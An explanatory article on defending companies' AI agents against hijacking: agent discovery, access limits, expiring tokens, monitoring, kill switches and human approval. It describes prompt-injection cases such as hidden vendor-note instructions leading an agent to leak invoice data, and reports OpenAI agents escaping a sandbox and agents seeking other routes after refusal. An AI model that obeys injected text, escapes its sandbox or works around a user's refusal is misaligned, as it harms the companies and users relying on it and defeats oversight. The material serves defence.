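On CyberArk's podcast in November 2025, Lazarovitz recommended a four-part programme to prevent attackers from taking over a company's own agents: discovering the agents, securing their access, detecting and responding to attacks, and managing the creation and retirement of agent identities. CyberArk's Secure AI Agents product has the same four functions, according to Help Net Security's *CyberArk launches Secure AI Agents to safeguard privileged AI identities*. The Labs helped the product's developers block attacks that had worked on the Labs' own test agents, but no independent test of the product seems to exist.

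### Discovering agents

A security team first has to learn which agents the company runs, who owns them and what they can reach. Lazarovitz advises the team to find out what technology the developers are using before any agent goes into production. Discovery gives the team a chance to notice that an agent built to list orders can also send invoices, and to fix that before an attacker finds it, but it doesn't stop an attack by itself.

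Discovery is harder when employees install agents themselves. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, notes that agents on people's own computers are hard to manage from a central register. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that a company keep a register of agents and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. An overlooked agent would then stop working. But the rule would miss an agent that works inside an employee's browser session, because its actions look like the employee's to other systems.

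### Limits outside the model

In March 2025 Lazarovitz told companies not to rely on the model to enforce security, since jailbreaks and prompt injections can get around its rules. "Instead, enforce limits at the access layer," he said on CyberArk's podcast. For example, a company could give its invoice agent a database account that can't read bank details. This would block access to them whatever the model outputs, while an instruction never to reveal them works only if the model follows it every time.

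Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* makes the same distinction. It classes filters against prompt injection as a soft defence, because language models can't perfectly separate instructions from data. It counts cutting an agent's tools and permissions as a hard defence. For instance, an agent that reads email to prepare for meetings needs a tool for reading email but not one for writing it. Unit 42 now has the same owner as CyberArk, so its agreement isn't independent. The six agencies also say that input controls only partly mitigate these risks.

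Some models have become much harder to hijack since Lazarovitz gave this advice. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Anthropic model, so attacks designed for the current ones might do better. The gap between the two companies' models also supports his rule, because a company that switched models could lose most of its protection against hijacking but would keep the limits on its database account.

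Access limits can fail even when every permission is correct. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report and then ask to send it to the auditor. The agent may read the invoices, write the report and email the auditor, so each step passes a permission check, even though together the steps send data the user had prohibited it from sending.

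### Splitting tasks between agents

Splitting up large automations, as Lazarovitz advises, also sets limits outside the model. If one agent analyses security logs and another carries out the response, an attacker who plants instructions in a log entry can hijack the first agent, but that agent has no permission to block accounts or shut down servers.

The first agent still has to tell the second what it found. If it falsely reports that an intruder has taken over the finance director's account, the second may lock the director out. The second agent therefore needs to check the evidence itself or accept only a few fixed kinds of report. The six agencies recommend strict controls on these handoffs and warn that when one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent affects both.

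Splitting also helps less if a single agent directs the others. Lazarovitz said in November 2025 that such an orchestrator would probably be more exposed to tool misuse because it has many tools.

### Access that expires

Under zero standing privileges, an agent has no permanent permissions. It gets access for a task and loses it afterwards, usually through a token that expires. Lazarovitz recommends this most strongly for agents with wide access.

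The following example is this reference's own. A permanent key is exposed to theft for 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. Suppose the agent instead performs 20 two-minute tasks a day, with a token that expires at the end of each task:

20 × 2 minutes × 365 days = 14,600 minutes, or about 243 hours a year

That is 2.8% of the original exposure. This figure understates the benefit, because a thief can use a stolen permanent key until someone replaces it but can use a stolen token for two minutes at most.

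Short-lived access does not stop an injection that arrives during a task, because the agent reads the attacker's text only while it is working and its access is live. In the attack on the financial service, a two-minute token for both the order and invoice tools would not have stopped the attack. A token limited to the order tool would have stopped it, regardless of when the token expired.

CyberArk's product applies these ideas through a gateway that uses MCP. When the agent asks for a list of orders, the gateway can check the agent's permissions, supply the credential for that request and return the records. The agent never needs to store the credential, so an attacker who copies its files won't find it. The security team can also see the agent's requests in one place.

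Lazarovitz credits much of this to MCP, but MCP doesn't guarantee it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) explains that the protocol relies on existing standards such as OAuth to authorise access. A developer could still connect a tool through MCP using a permanent key stored in a text file. A gateway also concentrates risk, because an attacker who breaks into it may gain access to everything it connects.

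The MCP servers behind a gateway can also be a weakness. Unit 42 describes "rug pull" attacks, in which an attacker alters a server's code after companies have adopted it, so companies that install updates also install the malicious version. Unit 42 considers servers run by a trusted organisation safer, though an agent can still misuse their tools. NIST notes that someone could request passwords through an MCP feature that lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information. The protocol warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

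No one seems to have independently measured how much zero standing privileges or an MCP gateway reduces successful attacks on agents. The arithmetic above shows how long a credential is exposed, but not how often attackers would have stolen it.

### Rebuilding the invoice agent

The following redesign of the financial service's agent is also this reference's own, based on Lazarovitz's rules. The order agent gets read-only access to the orders of the vendor who is asking. It has no invoice tool and can't read balances or bank details.

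Vendors request invoices through a separate route. The vendor selects an order number on a form, and ordinary software retrieves the amount and bank details. After the vendor approves the recipient and contents, the software sends the invoice only to an address already on file. It never passes the shipping address to a language model as part of the request.

If an attacker now puts instructions in the address field, the order agent may still follow them, but it cannot fetch the bank details or send an invoice. It could still show the vendor a false message, as Bunq's assistant did in Blue41's test. A filter on the address field would catch some of these attempts, and Lazarovitz recommends using one alongside the tighter permissions. The redesign is somewhat less convenient, because the vendor can no longer request both jobs in one conversation.

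### Detecting and responding

Third, Lazarovitz wants companies to monitor the prompts an agent receives, the model's responses and the actions that follow. If something looks suspicious, the system can demand another proof of identity, end the session or block access. An order agent that suddenly opens the invoice tool should be easy to spot, but one that only displays a misleading message would be harder to catch because its access looks normal.

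The agent could also send an invoice within seconds, before a security analyst has opened the alert. The six agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, and that a hijacked agent's actions may look legitimate because they are logged under a trusted identity. Asking for another proof of identity also requires a person to provide it, and there may be nobody available when an agent runs at night.

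Automated checks before each action avoid that delay. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, so it can recognise raw invoice rows inside a report. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they also used it to block actions, one agent completed a harmful action in 5.0% of tests, down from 43.3%, and completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. In Anthropic's test of its own automated check, the check stopped 89% of dangerous commands. Neither study tested CyberArk's monitoring. Both support checking actions during a session, but some harmful actions got through in each.

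### Creating and retiring identities

The fourth part covers an agent's identity from creation to removal, with records that people can audit. It helps against attackers mainly by removing credentials nobody needs any more. NIST warns that agents can themselves find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain further access. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on exposed credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion.

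An agent's permissions need review while it is running, as well as when it starts and retires. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems and email, and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to approve payments. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request. Some agents also create sub-agents for a single job, and manual sign-off can't keep up with identities that last a few minutes.

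### Delegation and the kill switch

In their OpenClaw post, Lazarovitz and Cherp add controls that involve the agent's user. The first replaces impersonation with delegation. If the payroll manager's agent works inside her browser session, the payroll system records its actions as hers. With delegation, the agent acts for her under its own recorded identity, so the company can tell from the log which of them acted and can give the agent fewer permissions than she has.

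Delegation doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what a hijacked agent can do and makes its actions easier to trace. The usual standard is OAuth, in which a user authorises a service to issue a token to another program. Unit 42 calls OAuth secure but says it has "blind spots", including agents that operate a computer or browser as a person would. Such an agent can click through pages where the user is already signed in, without its own token.

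OAuth has gaps even when agents use tokens. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* explains that OAuth's rules for exchanging tokens let one party obtain a token on behalf of another, but don't fully describe the relationship between agent and user. Systems may interpret the same token differently and grant too much access. NIST says newer specifications allow more detailed permissions, but some of this work is unfinished.

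Delegation also makes the kill switch practical. Lazarovitz and Cherp want companies to be able to suspend an agent's identity and stop its processes without interrupting the user's session. If the agent shares the user's login, cutting off its access also signs the user out. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents.

A kill switch can limit an attack only after someone notices it. It can't recover bank details that have left the company or cancel other credentials the agent has copied. Lazarovitz and Cherp also recommend running agents in an isolated environment and allowing connections only to approved destinations. These restrictions work without anyone having to react, but OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a flaw in a package server they were allowed to use.

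### Can people approve the risky actions?

Lazarovitz and Cherp want a person to approve financial transactions and changes to system files. For high-risk or destructive actions, they recommend confirmation through a separate channel, such as a notification on the user's phone. An agent that controls the browser could click an approval button in it, but it can't normally reach the phone. Both kinds of approval still depend on the person recognising a bad request.

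Hossain and colleagues tested how well people do this. They assigned each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. The table leaves out the screen that added only technical details to the ordinary prompt.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
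| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| History with a summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, although the sample was too small to show that the summary was better than the plain history. Even with the summary, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took about half a minute per decision, so 100 requests a day would take about 55 minutes.

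Anthropic's much larger study found worse results. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative. The testers also weren't risking their own code. But Anthropic's data on real use also suggest that people approve prompts out of habit, since users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval.

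Other studies describe how the habit develops. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents harming files. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

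This evidence is strongest against asking people to approve every step. Lazarovitz and Cherp recommend requiring approval for a few kinds of action, which should reduce fatigue. The isolated environments they recommend could also help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts when its coding agent could act freely inside such an environment. But fewer prompts may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. An approval screen for a payment should at least show the recipient, the amount and where the request came from.

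Denying an agent permission may not stop it either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses, so the company still needs access limits that block the other routes.

### What public bodies recommend

The May 2026 guidance from the six agencies is close to Lazarovitz's position. The agencies write that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" agents can introduce, and they recommend a separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action.

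The agencies are more cautious than Lazarovitz about where to use agents. They want organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether simpler solutions would do. Lazarovitz presents secure access as a way for companies to connect agents to production systems such as databases and Salesforce. The agencies doubt that anyone can yet verify such a setup reliably, because methods for evaluating agents are immature and only partly reflect real conditions.

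NIST agrees that agents need their own identities and credentials, but it has not settled how to apply least privilege to them. In their February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues asked how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. They received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments but not its planned practice guide.
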